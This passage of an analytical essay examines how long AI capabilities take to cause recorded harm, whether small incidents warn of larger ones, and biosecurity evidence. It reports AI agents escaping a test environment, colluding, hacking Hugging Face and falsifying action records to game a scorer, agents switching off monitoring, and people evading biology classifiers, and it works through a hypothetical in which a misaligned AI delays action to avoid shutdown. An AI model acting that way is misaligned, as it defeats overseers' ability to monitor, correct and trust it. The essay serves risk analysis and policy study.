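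Incident databases do not yet help much in measuring the trend. Allmendinger and colleagues could date 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents by when the harm began. For the other 865, or 46 percent, they had to use the date under which the database listed each one. If reporting became faster, lags calculated from those dates would shrink even if the harms came no sooner.

### Cases chosen because they caused harm

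Voice cloning, synthetic images and automated fraud are in the table because people have used them to do harm. A capability that researchers demonstrated in 2016 but nobody has misused would be missing, however long it had been available. Face2Face would probably have been missing in 2019 for that reason.

Leaving out capabilities that have not yet had an incident makes the typical lag look too short. In an invented example, researchers follow five capabilities from the dates they were demonstrated. Three have a first incident, after 9, 23 and 40 months. The other two have had none after 36 and 60 months. The median of the three observed lags is 23 months, but three of the five capabilities went longer than that without an incident.

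The two unfinished cases are right-censored. Their lags are unknown, but they must be longer than 36 and 60 months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses that information. At each month with an incident, it multiplies the share of capabilities still without one by the fraction that got through that month:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all incident months up to t

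Here d is the number of incidents in that month, and n is the number of capabilities that researchers were still following just before that month and that had not yet had an incident.

| Month | What happens | n | Estimated share without an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | First incident | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 23 | Second incident | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 36 | One capability's record ends | 3 | 0.60 |
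| 40 | Third incident | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 60 | The last capability's record ends | 1 | 0.30 |

The capability followed for 36 months counts in n at months 9 and 23, because researchers know it had not yet appeared in the records by then. It no longer counts at month 40, because they don't yet know whether it will have appeared by that point. The median is month 40, the first month in which the estimated share falls to 0.5 or below. Including the unfinished cases therefore raises the median from 23 months to 40.

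The result is fragile because it is based on only five capabilities. Without the incident at month 40, the share would have stayed at 0.60 and there would be no median to report. The method also assumes that capabilities whose records end early are as likely to cause harm later as those that researchers keep following. This assumption fails if newer capabilities cause harm sooner, because they also have the shortest records. Unreported harm is counted as no harm, which makes the estimated lag too long.

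The Kaplan-Meier method can't correct the table at the start of this section, because all four capabilities in the table led to harm and no one has listed comparable capabilities that haven't. The table is good evidence that harm can immediately follow an easy-to-use tool, and it allows some comparison of causes. But it can't show how long a new capability usually takes to cause harm, or what share ever do.

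A better sample would start from a list of possible misuses written before the outcomes were known. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set out possible misuses in the digital, physical and political domains, including automated spear phishing. Researchers could date a demonstration of each one and record either when it first caused harm or how long it has gone without causing any. Such a list has its own bias, because experts tend to name the misuses they find most plausible, which may arrive sooner than average. It also omits the misuses nobody thought of. Goldstein and Sastry note the same limit in their own framework, which can reduce uncertainty only about misuses that someone has thought to investigate.

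## The argument that small incidents warn of larger dangers

Many people who worry about AI disasters expect smaller ones to come first. A modest theft or a failed attack would show what the technology can do, and governments would act before anyone did the same thing on a larger scale. This expectation makes waiting look safe, because if a warning will probably come, a government can put off costly restrictions until it does.

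For the argument to work, five things have to be true:

1. A capability that can do severe harm first passes through a stage at which it can do only small harm.
2. Someone uses it at that stage.
3. People notice the harm and attribute it to AI.
4. The harm enters the record early enough to act on.
5. Those who can act do so.

All five premises together can be unlikely to hold even if each one is fairly likely. For example, if each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The 80 percent is invented, and the premises aren't really independent, since a harm that people can easily trace to AI is also easier to act on.

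People often call a small incident that points to a larger danger a "warning shot", but definitions vary. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition under which a warning shot has to be a global catastrophe, and uses "warning sign" for any event that increases concern about a risk, however little damage it does. "Warning sign" fits the recorded AI incidents better, because none comes close to a global catastrophe.

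### Does small harm come before severe harm?

Deepfakes fit this premise best. The first face swaps, mostly of actresses, appeared well over a year before undressing software made it easy to abuse large numbers of private individuals.

Voice cloning fits this argument less well. The alleged theft from the energy firm in March 2019 was worth about $243,000, and the one in January 2020 was worth $35 million. In the second case the thieves chose a richer company and told a more elaborate story, but nothing in the accounts of the two cases suggests that they needed better software. If they did not, the capability for the larger theft already existed at the time of the smaller one.

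The cases of automated fraud did not progress from small to large. The Shanghai group that beat face checks to issue 500 million yuan of fake invoices came to light in 2021, about four years before the man in Nanjing who got past similar checks and took a little over $2,000.

Some dangers may not appear in a smaller form first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argue this about their main concern, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the Moon.

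Even an incomplete ability can lead to failed attempts, which the AI Incident Database would list as near harms. This argument seems right for misuse by large numbers of amateurs, some of whom will fail in public. It is much less convincing for failures that may go unnoticed, such as a ruined experiment by someone trying to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help.

### Would an offender wait?

Human criminals seldom have a reason to save a working method for later. Reddit users posted face swaps as soon as they could make them. Criminals took years to adopt automated phishing, probably because they had cheaper methods rather than because they were waiting for a bigger opportunity.

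If an AI system with harmful aims of its own understood that a failed attempt could get it retrained or shut down, it might well do nothing suspicious until it expected to succeed. The most dangerous systems would then give the least warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would give none, because it would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people stop it.

Such a system also risks being replaced while it waits, since AI companies replace their models often, and a successor might have different aims. But this risk has to be very high to make acting now the better choice. Suppose an attempt today would succeed one time in 100, and an attempt next year nine times in ten (both figures are invented). Waiting is then better as long as the system has more than about a 1.1 percent chance of still being in use next year (0.01 / 0.9). The case for waiting is stronger still if the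 system expects its successors to share its aims.

A more promising reply is that not every AI system will be patient or good at judging its chances. Companies run many copies of many models, and at least one will probably act on a bad plan at some point. Such failures would be real warnings, but mostly about impatient systems, and a record of attempts can't show how many other systems held back.

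### Would anyone blame AI?

People quickly recognized AI's role in the first face-swap videos, but its role in the energy-firm theft is still uncertain, and victims of AI-written emails rarely suspect it. People have also blamed AI wrongly, as police did over the Pennsylvania cheerleader's probably genuine video, and such false alarms make later true ones easier to dismiss.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how a much larger harm could unfold the same way in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). In her scenario, an AI system that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage and another blames a bad software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has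 lost interest, and some people don't believe it.

The scenario is probably too pessimistic about a disaster of that size, because thousands of deaths would bring a long and well-funded investigation, which the theft of €220,000 did not. It is more realistic for small harms, which get little investigation even though the argument depends on recognizing them.

AI companies' logs can fill part of the gap, except for open-weight models. But someone has to look for the evidence and then decide to publish it.

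### The timing condition

A warning comes in time only if

lag + response time < time from small-harm capability to severe-harm capability

Here, the lag is the time between a capability becoming able to cause small harm and the first public report of such harm. The response time is the time from that report until a measure that could prevent the severe harm takes effect. If severe harm becomes possible 24 months after small harm does, and the first report takes 15 months, nine months remain to respond.

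The dates for voice cloning and face swapping allow a rough check. They show when harm happened, not when it became possible, so the time available was probably shorter than it looks. All figures are in months from the first known harm.

| Event | Voice cloning | Face swapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First report | 5 to 6 | 1 |
| A rule takes effect | 59 (FCC ruling) | 20 (Virginia) |
| Much larger harm | 10 ($35 million theft) | 52 to 62 (lasting rise in incidents) |

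For voice cloning, the condition was missed by about four years. For face swapping, it seems to have been met, since Virginia's law took effect at least 32 months before the lasting rise in deepfake incidents. The law was early but too limited to prevent that rise, because one state could do little about software that people were using all over the world.

The same delays matter more if the technology improves quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon: the length of a task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which gives

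growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

The alleged theft from the energy firm came nine months after Google's voice-cloning paper and 23 months after Lyrebird's announcement. At METR's rate, task length grows about sixfold in nine months and about 80-fold in 23. The table also includes the delays that followed. Its five-month figure is the low estimate of how long the energy firm's loss stayed private, and its 19-month figure is the time from the first press report on the Reddit videos to Virginia's law.

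| Time counted | Growth, starting with a 9-month lag | Growth, starting with a 23-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until the first harm | 6 times | 80 times |
| Plus 5 months until the first report | 15 times | 220 times |
| Plus 19 months until a law takes effect | 570 times | 8,500 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last for the 33 or 47 months in the bottom row. If it does, a legislature that moved as fast as Virginia's would be regulating AI that could do tasks hundreds or thousands of times as long as those the AI that first concerned it could do.

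Task length does not measure danger. Cloning a voice takes seconds and may cost a company millions, while a model that finishes a week of routine database work may pose no danger. A sixfold increase in task length doesn't mean six times as much harm or show that a model has gained any particular dangerous ability. The calculation only illustrates how much can change during a delay that would matter less if the technology improved more slowly.

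The figures aren't a straightforward measure of ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

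Progress also varies with the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Harmful plans that require such judgment might become possible much later than the trend in software suggests.

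The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But small errors compound, so if the true figure is 10 percent longer or shorter than 3.6 months, growth over 23 months could be anywhere from 56 to 137 times. The choice of period matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the years since 2019, which would mean growth of only about 12 times over 23 months.

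### Do warnings make governments act?

History offers some support for the view that incidents prompt governments to act. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 began to phase in double hulls for tankers. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the chemicals responsible two years later. The US passed a law on research ethics in 1974, two years after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated.

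Other cases from AI Impacts are less encouraging. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way. Suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory led to no significant change in policy on risky virus research. Europeans turned against genetically modified food after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which had much to do with genetically modified food. These examples can't show how often warnings work, because AI Impacts chose events that people had used to argue for new policies, and nobody has a list of the events that everyone ignored.

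Even the successes took a year or two. At METR's rate, task length would grow tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than a fact they observe. By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised only to change their mind if something convinces them.

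Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Since it obviously couldn't carry out the threats, people found them funny and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Gwern expects most early signs to look like this, because a system that isn't yet dangerous will look incompetent when it tries something dangerous. He compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators usually find a series of earlier faults that did no damage but each made the people in charge a little more comfortable with the risk.

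This is a good argument against waiting for a warning that nobody has defined. It is weaker against someone who says in advance which event would change their mind and what they would then do, though they may not keep that commitment. Elmore recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree that a model deliberately deceiving its developers would be grounds for stopping. When an experiment at Anthropic produced behavior of that kind, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the opportunity to act passed.

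Yudkowsky and Soares argue that society isn't ready to use a warning. They contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and correct them, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developers can't trace the cause in the same way, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare.

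They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they needed to develop AI faster to defend against the next one. Shocks can produce drastic policies, but these tend to be policies that somebody already wanted. They cite the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which had been organized mainly from Afghanistan.

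Elmore is equally critical of waiting for disasters but more hopeful about preparation. She argues that an event works as a warning if people already know it would confirm the danger, recognize it quickly, and can see a next step. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She knew enough about linguistics to have a view on what a machine that could converse would mean, and within months of seeing one she had left her job and founded PauseAI US. In a comment on her essay, Stefan Torges adds that ChatGPT also set off a burst of policymaking, although little of it lasted.

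American regulation of voice cloning gives the preparation view some support. The FCC's inquiry was already open when the fake Biden calls went out, which probably helped it rule within weeks. But the calls also clearly fell under the FCC's authority over robocalls and concerned a presidential election, so preparation may explain only part of the speed. Congress, by contrast, had years of warnings about sexual deepfakes before it acted in 2025.

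### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped their isolated test environment while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models. Without instructions from a human attacker, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
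| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 July | Agents begin the attack | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the intrusion | 10 |
| 3 August | Leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 23 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | 46 |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 81 |
| 16 November | California sues | 128 |

The outside investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and stealing the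 answers seemed to be a lesser aim.

The damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. If agents like these ever cause severe harm, this case will fit the premise that small harm comes first. Whether they will is unknown, so the case is right-censored for now.

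The agents also did not wait for a better opportunity. This is only limited evidence against the idea that AI systems will hide their intentions until they can succeed, because these agents were trying to pass a test, not carry out a long-term plan against people. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they examined. Agents that wanted to hide from investigators could have put the same effort into hiding from them.

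OpenAI could identify the cause because the agents were its own, and the intrusion became public within ten days. Other break-ins took longer to surface. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had hacked outside organizations, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records. Meta disclosed another break-in on 6 August. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and that it had made only 27 of them public. If that is true, a researcher who relied on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

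Outside investigations also depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI set the scope of this one and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations.

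The disclosure was very fast compared with METR's trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows by only 6 or 7 percent in ten days. By the time California sued, that length would have a little more than doubled.

It is harder to explain why this incident drew a strong reaction in August when earlier ones had drawn nothing comparable. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding agent to automate most of the work in several successful operations. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used chatbots to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that a new model had escaped its test environment. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions,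 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Digital Spirits, a newsletter on AI policy, suggests that the July intrusion got public attention partly because the companies themselves said it mattered. News of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security firms. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Gwern's view that a warning's effect depends on how people interpret it. But the July case also differed in that the agents acted without a human attacker and, as the newsletter notes, showed unusually advanced hacking skill. One incident that got attention and a few that didn't aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

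So far the response has mainly been legal action and voluntary changes. OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. California's suit relies on older law, namely public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay $2,500 for each violation and give up any profits from the violations. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, and no law written in response to the intrusion is known to have taken effect.

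The suit came 128 days after the attack, while the first lawsuit found over a synthetic voice came 26 months after the energy-firm call. Like Grok's alleged victims, the state knew whom to sue, because the company had identified itself. But a quick lawsuit meets the timing condition only if it leads to something that prevents a worse incident. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls will be enough as agents become more capable. METR wants independent investigators to establish the root causes of such incidents, much as NASA did after Apollo 1.

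According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California cites both reports in its complaint.

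## Dangerous capabilities with no recorded harm

Investigators could examine the Hugging Face intrusion, but the public record contains no known attack for some of the dangers that worry people most, such as a biological weapon made with AI's help. These capabilities are right-censored, meaning that harm may still come later. The absence of known attacks so far is some evidence against the danger, and its strength depends on how likely an incident would have been by now if the danger were real.

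### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that attackers can and can't use some capability. If they can, each month brings a 1 in 24 chance of a recorded incident, so the first one arrives after 24 months on average. If they can't, the record stays empty. The probability that attackers can use it, after m quiet months, is then

P(usable) = 0.5 × (23/24)ᵐ / (0.5 × (23/24)ᵐ + 0.5)

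After a year, (23/24)¹² is about 0.60, and the probability has fallen from 50 percent to 0.30/0.80, or about 38 percent. After three years it is about 18 percent. A long period without recorded harm should therefore reassure the forecaster, though not completely.

The result rests on these assumptions:

- Even odds are a fair starting point.
- The capability stayed the same throughout the period.
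- If attackers can use it, somebody wants to, and the chance of an incident is the same every month.
- Twenty-four months is the right average.
- People would notice the incident, connect it with AI and make it public.
- Nobody wrongly reports an incident that didn't involve AI.

The third assumption fails badly for AI-written fraud, because the chance of an incident stayed low for years and then jumped when ChatGPT came out. A forecaster who started this calculation in August 2016, when researchers demonstrated automated phishing, would have lowered their estimate to 4 percent by the month of ChatGPT's release.

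Hidden incidents weaken the inference in two ways. Most incidents may stay hidden while a few become known, or some attackers may be so careful that none of their incidents ever become known. The table compares an invented example of each case with the original calculation.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After endless silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every incident becomes public | 38% | 18% | 0% |
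| One incident in five becomes public | 47% | 43% | 0% |
| Even chance that capable attackers leave no trace | 44% | 38% | 33% |

In the second row, the forecaster eventually reaches the correct conclusion, but far more slowly. In the third row, the probability never falls below one in three, however long the forecaster waits.

The same arithmetic applies when the first incident would be catastrophic. After three quiet years in the original example, the chance of a first incident in the following year is still about 7 percent (0.18 × 0.40). A bank could accept that risk for a forged invoice, because it would learn from the first case and prepare for the next, but a 7 percent chance of a pandemic would not be acceptable. Waiting for a recorded incident would give nobody time to act, because the first one would be the disaster itself. A very harmful attack also probably takes longer to prepare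 and tempts fewer people, which lengthens the average wait and makes each quiet year weaker evidence of safety.

### Warnings that have not come true yet

People often treat the absence of recorded harm as evidence against whoever warned of it. Scott Alexander illustrates this mistake in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because the warning was only that a dose might be dangerous.

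How much trust someone should lose over a warning that hasn't come true depends on the probability they gave. Alexander's example is the fear that sending Ukraine a new weapon might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Imagine two theories that start out equally likely, one that each new weapon carries a 2 percent risk and the other that it carries none. After three new weapons and no nuclear strike, the probability that the first theory is right falls only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. If the first theory were instead that each weapon carried a 90 percent risk, its probability would fall to about 0.1 percent.

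AI capability keeps rising, like the dose of the drug. A year without recorded harm from last year's models is decent evidence about those models, but the waiting period partly starts over with each more capable release. Alexander applies this to people who said that safety advocates had been wrong to worry about smaller models and so deserved no hearing about larger ones.

The argument has limits, some of which Alexander points out. It applies only when there is reason to expect the risk to rise. Someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy has no such reason and should lose credibility, at a rate that depends on the odds they gave. For AI, growing capability is a good reason to expect some dangers to grow, but it doesn't show that any particular one, such as an amateur making a pathogen, will eventually occur. Someone who warns only that something "might"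 happen can't lose credibility, so warnings would be easier to judge if people attached numbers to them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Nearly every assumption behind the 38 percent is doubtful for biological weapons. Few people want to start an epidemic, and those who do would need to do long and difficult laboratory work. States hide such work, sometimes from the people doing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the Soviet program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A deliberate release could also be mistaken for a natural outbreak. The lack of recorded harm is therefore weak evidence about whether AI helps people do this work, and it makes more sense to test that directly.

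*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions working without instruction on five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a virus not known to cause disease. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

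Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, but that gap could just about be chance. AI users also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

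This is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore have missed a doubling 64 percent of the time, and it would have found nothing about 95 percent of the time if AI made no difference. Someone who started at even odds between those two possibilities, and learned only that the result was not significant, should end at

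0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40

The headline result lowers the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to 40, about as much as a quiet year did in the earlier example. It lowers the probability of a tripling, which the trial was more likely to detect, to 22 percent.

The trial also tested mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

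The models may have helped so little because they gave bad advice, or because the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which involved assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21.

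That figure is an upper limit, since some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, the reanalysis suggests that the result may not last long, because developers can correct bad advice in the next model faster than people can acquire practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the best way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

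AI already helped novices a lot with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a limit of 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so people had not learned to get the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

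The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices. If so, a trial of novices doing laboratory work tested both the people and the kind of work that AI helps least.

Better laboratory skills would raise the risk of an attack, but less than proportionally. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. That seems reasonable, because an attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the wish to attack.

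### What companies say about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds to classify its models' chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts whose skill is the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and in November judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed,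 but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology in the agent's July 2025 system card, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

These judgments and the trial, in which AI made no significant difference, may both be right. Mythos 5.2 came out more than 14 months after the trial ended. CB-1 also concerns people with a basic technical background, who can probably spot a wrong answer more often than most of the trial's participants could. And a company may treat a model as dangerous only because it could not rule the danger out. But the companies judge their own products, and crossing a threshold costs them money, so a finding that a model has not yet crossed one deserves more outside checking than a finding that it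 has.

Anthropic also acted on its verdict by launching the public version of Mythos 5, called Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest Fable model still has strong biology safeguards, and organizations must apply for access to its Mythos counterpart. For these models, the response came before any recorded harm, whereas the laws and lawsuits over voice cloning and sexual deepfakes all came after harm had been recorded.

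Blocking biology questions on the leading model may help only briefly, because other developers can publish models without such blocks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If the gap is similar for biology, the blocks would delay access to comparable answers by less than a year.

### Tests and near misses

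Capability tests can give the earliest signal, because researchers can run them before anyone misuses a model or even before its release. At the start of 2024, models first beat biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions. Late that year, they began writing laboratory procedures that AISI judged workable. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026).

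The summer trial then found no significant effect. The test results were therefore either a false alarm or an early warning, and nobody can yet tell which. AISI's own work with people gives some support to the second reading. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet, though carrying out such a plan is much harder than writing one.

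*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that tests measure how much closer a model brings a particular kind of person to causing a particular harm. In August 2026, for example, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. The ability is striking and new, but it took experts, specially trained models and a well-equipped laboratory. The result is good evidence of what a state program could do and almost none of what an amateur could do. A single test score can't distinguish between those two levels of risk, and no score shows whether anybody intends harm.

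Near misses are closer to real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for cases of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users or developers don't share, and related behavior such as ignoring direct instructions. They used screenshots and links to AI conversations posted on X rather than news reports. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. None was catastrophic, though some caused real harm, such as the deletion of a user's files.

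The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone doesn't explain the increase. Increased use might explain it, since the comparison doesn't measure how many people had started to let AI agents work on their computers. The method is quick, because a post can appear within minutes of the event, but it depends on users who are annoyed or amused enough to share what happened. It therefore misses people trying to make weapons, who won't post their transcripts.

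### Five biology cases from one company

AI companies' threat reports are the closest thing to a record of attempted misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A military research institute was to carry out the research. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the operator returned within days, and the platform began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies.

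In another case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also left two projects on venoms and toxins largely unblocked, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

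It is unclear whether these cases were near misses. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same tools as their American and European colleagues. That may well be the more likely explanation for most of the cases. They do show that trained scientists with laboratories want these models and will work around controls to get them. For the earlier calculation, this makes it more plausible that somebody would use a dangerous capability, but it doesn't show that anyone has.

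Anthropic found most of the cases in May and published them in September, about four months later. It had been quicker to disclose the Chinese state hacking campaign, which it detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. In both instances the company chose when to publish, and it could have published nothing.

### Duties to report

Two sets of laws now require some reports. The table gives their main deadlines and their status in December 2026.

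| Duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
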